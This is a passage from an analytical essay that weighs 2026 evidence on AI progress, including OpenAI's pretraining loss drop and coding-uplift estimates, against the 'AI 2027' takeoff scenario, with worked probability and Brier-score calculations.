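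nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length, and AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it could be the same one-time gain arriving later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the new forecasts moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

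### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI supplied more evidence of acceleration in November, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before companies train it to be useful. It is a log score with the sign reversed, averaged over many small pieces of text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 means the model gives the correct next piece of text about 2% more probability on average, and 0.156 means about 17% more.

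AI may not have caused the drop. gw (2026), a LessWrong user, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to train larger models, so the drop may be delayed progress arriving all at once. Two years at the old rate would produce a drop of 0.044, while nine months at the new rate produces 0.117, so the delay would explain less than half of the drop. But those failed attempts may have made the old rate too low, and OpenAI could also use computing power it had built up in the meantime.

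Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and cautioned that loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that the trend in OpenAI's loss had a break but the trends in two capability indices had no matching one. Since *AI 2027* contains no prediction about loss, these data bear only on whether progress is speeding up and can't change the scenario's grade.

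### What early pace can show about a takeoff

One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of normal progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap after that. Most of the grades concern the first story. As with the standard run in *The Limits to Growth*, a good fit during steady growth provides little evidence about a later turn, because the turn depends on feedback that has barely begun.

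A calculation based on the August update shows how sensitive the date of the turn is. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was about 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI would take over coding when uplift reached 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other estimates of current uplift give very different dates:

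| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis | AI takes over coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. But the gap between 1.04 and 1.2 alone moves the date by a year, and few outside observers could tell those two values apart.

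Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosive takeoff and people who expect slower change make similar predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland objected that useful evidence will appear earlier if people look for it carefully, and the critic softened the claim. The pace multiplier is not very useful for telling the two views apart. Suppose a pace of 60–90% had a 75% chance if a takeoff is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Someone who began with even odds and then saw that pace should put the chance of a takeoff at 56%. An acceleration caused by AI itself is better evidence, because it shows that the feedback has started. If it had a 30% chance if a takeoff is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, seeing it should move someone from even odds to 86%.

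Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, not whether an automated researcher would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that takes a long time to collect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the automated researcher arrives in 2027, and a 50% chance that, if it does, the broader AI soon follows. If METR's report leads them to double the first figure, the chance of both rises from 15% to 30%, but the 50% stays the same. Measuring how fast events follow the scenario's early chapters can't change the 50% either.

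The measurements may also become less reliable just when they matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected that nobody could be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

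Unlike the scenario, the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives probabilities. If AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, someone who said 65% will get a Brier score of 0.12 and someone who said 35% will get 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so unless they define "substantial" before the end of 2027, anyone who was wrong will be able to blame a slowdown.
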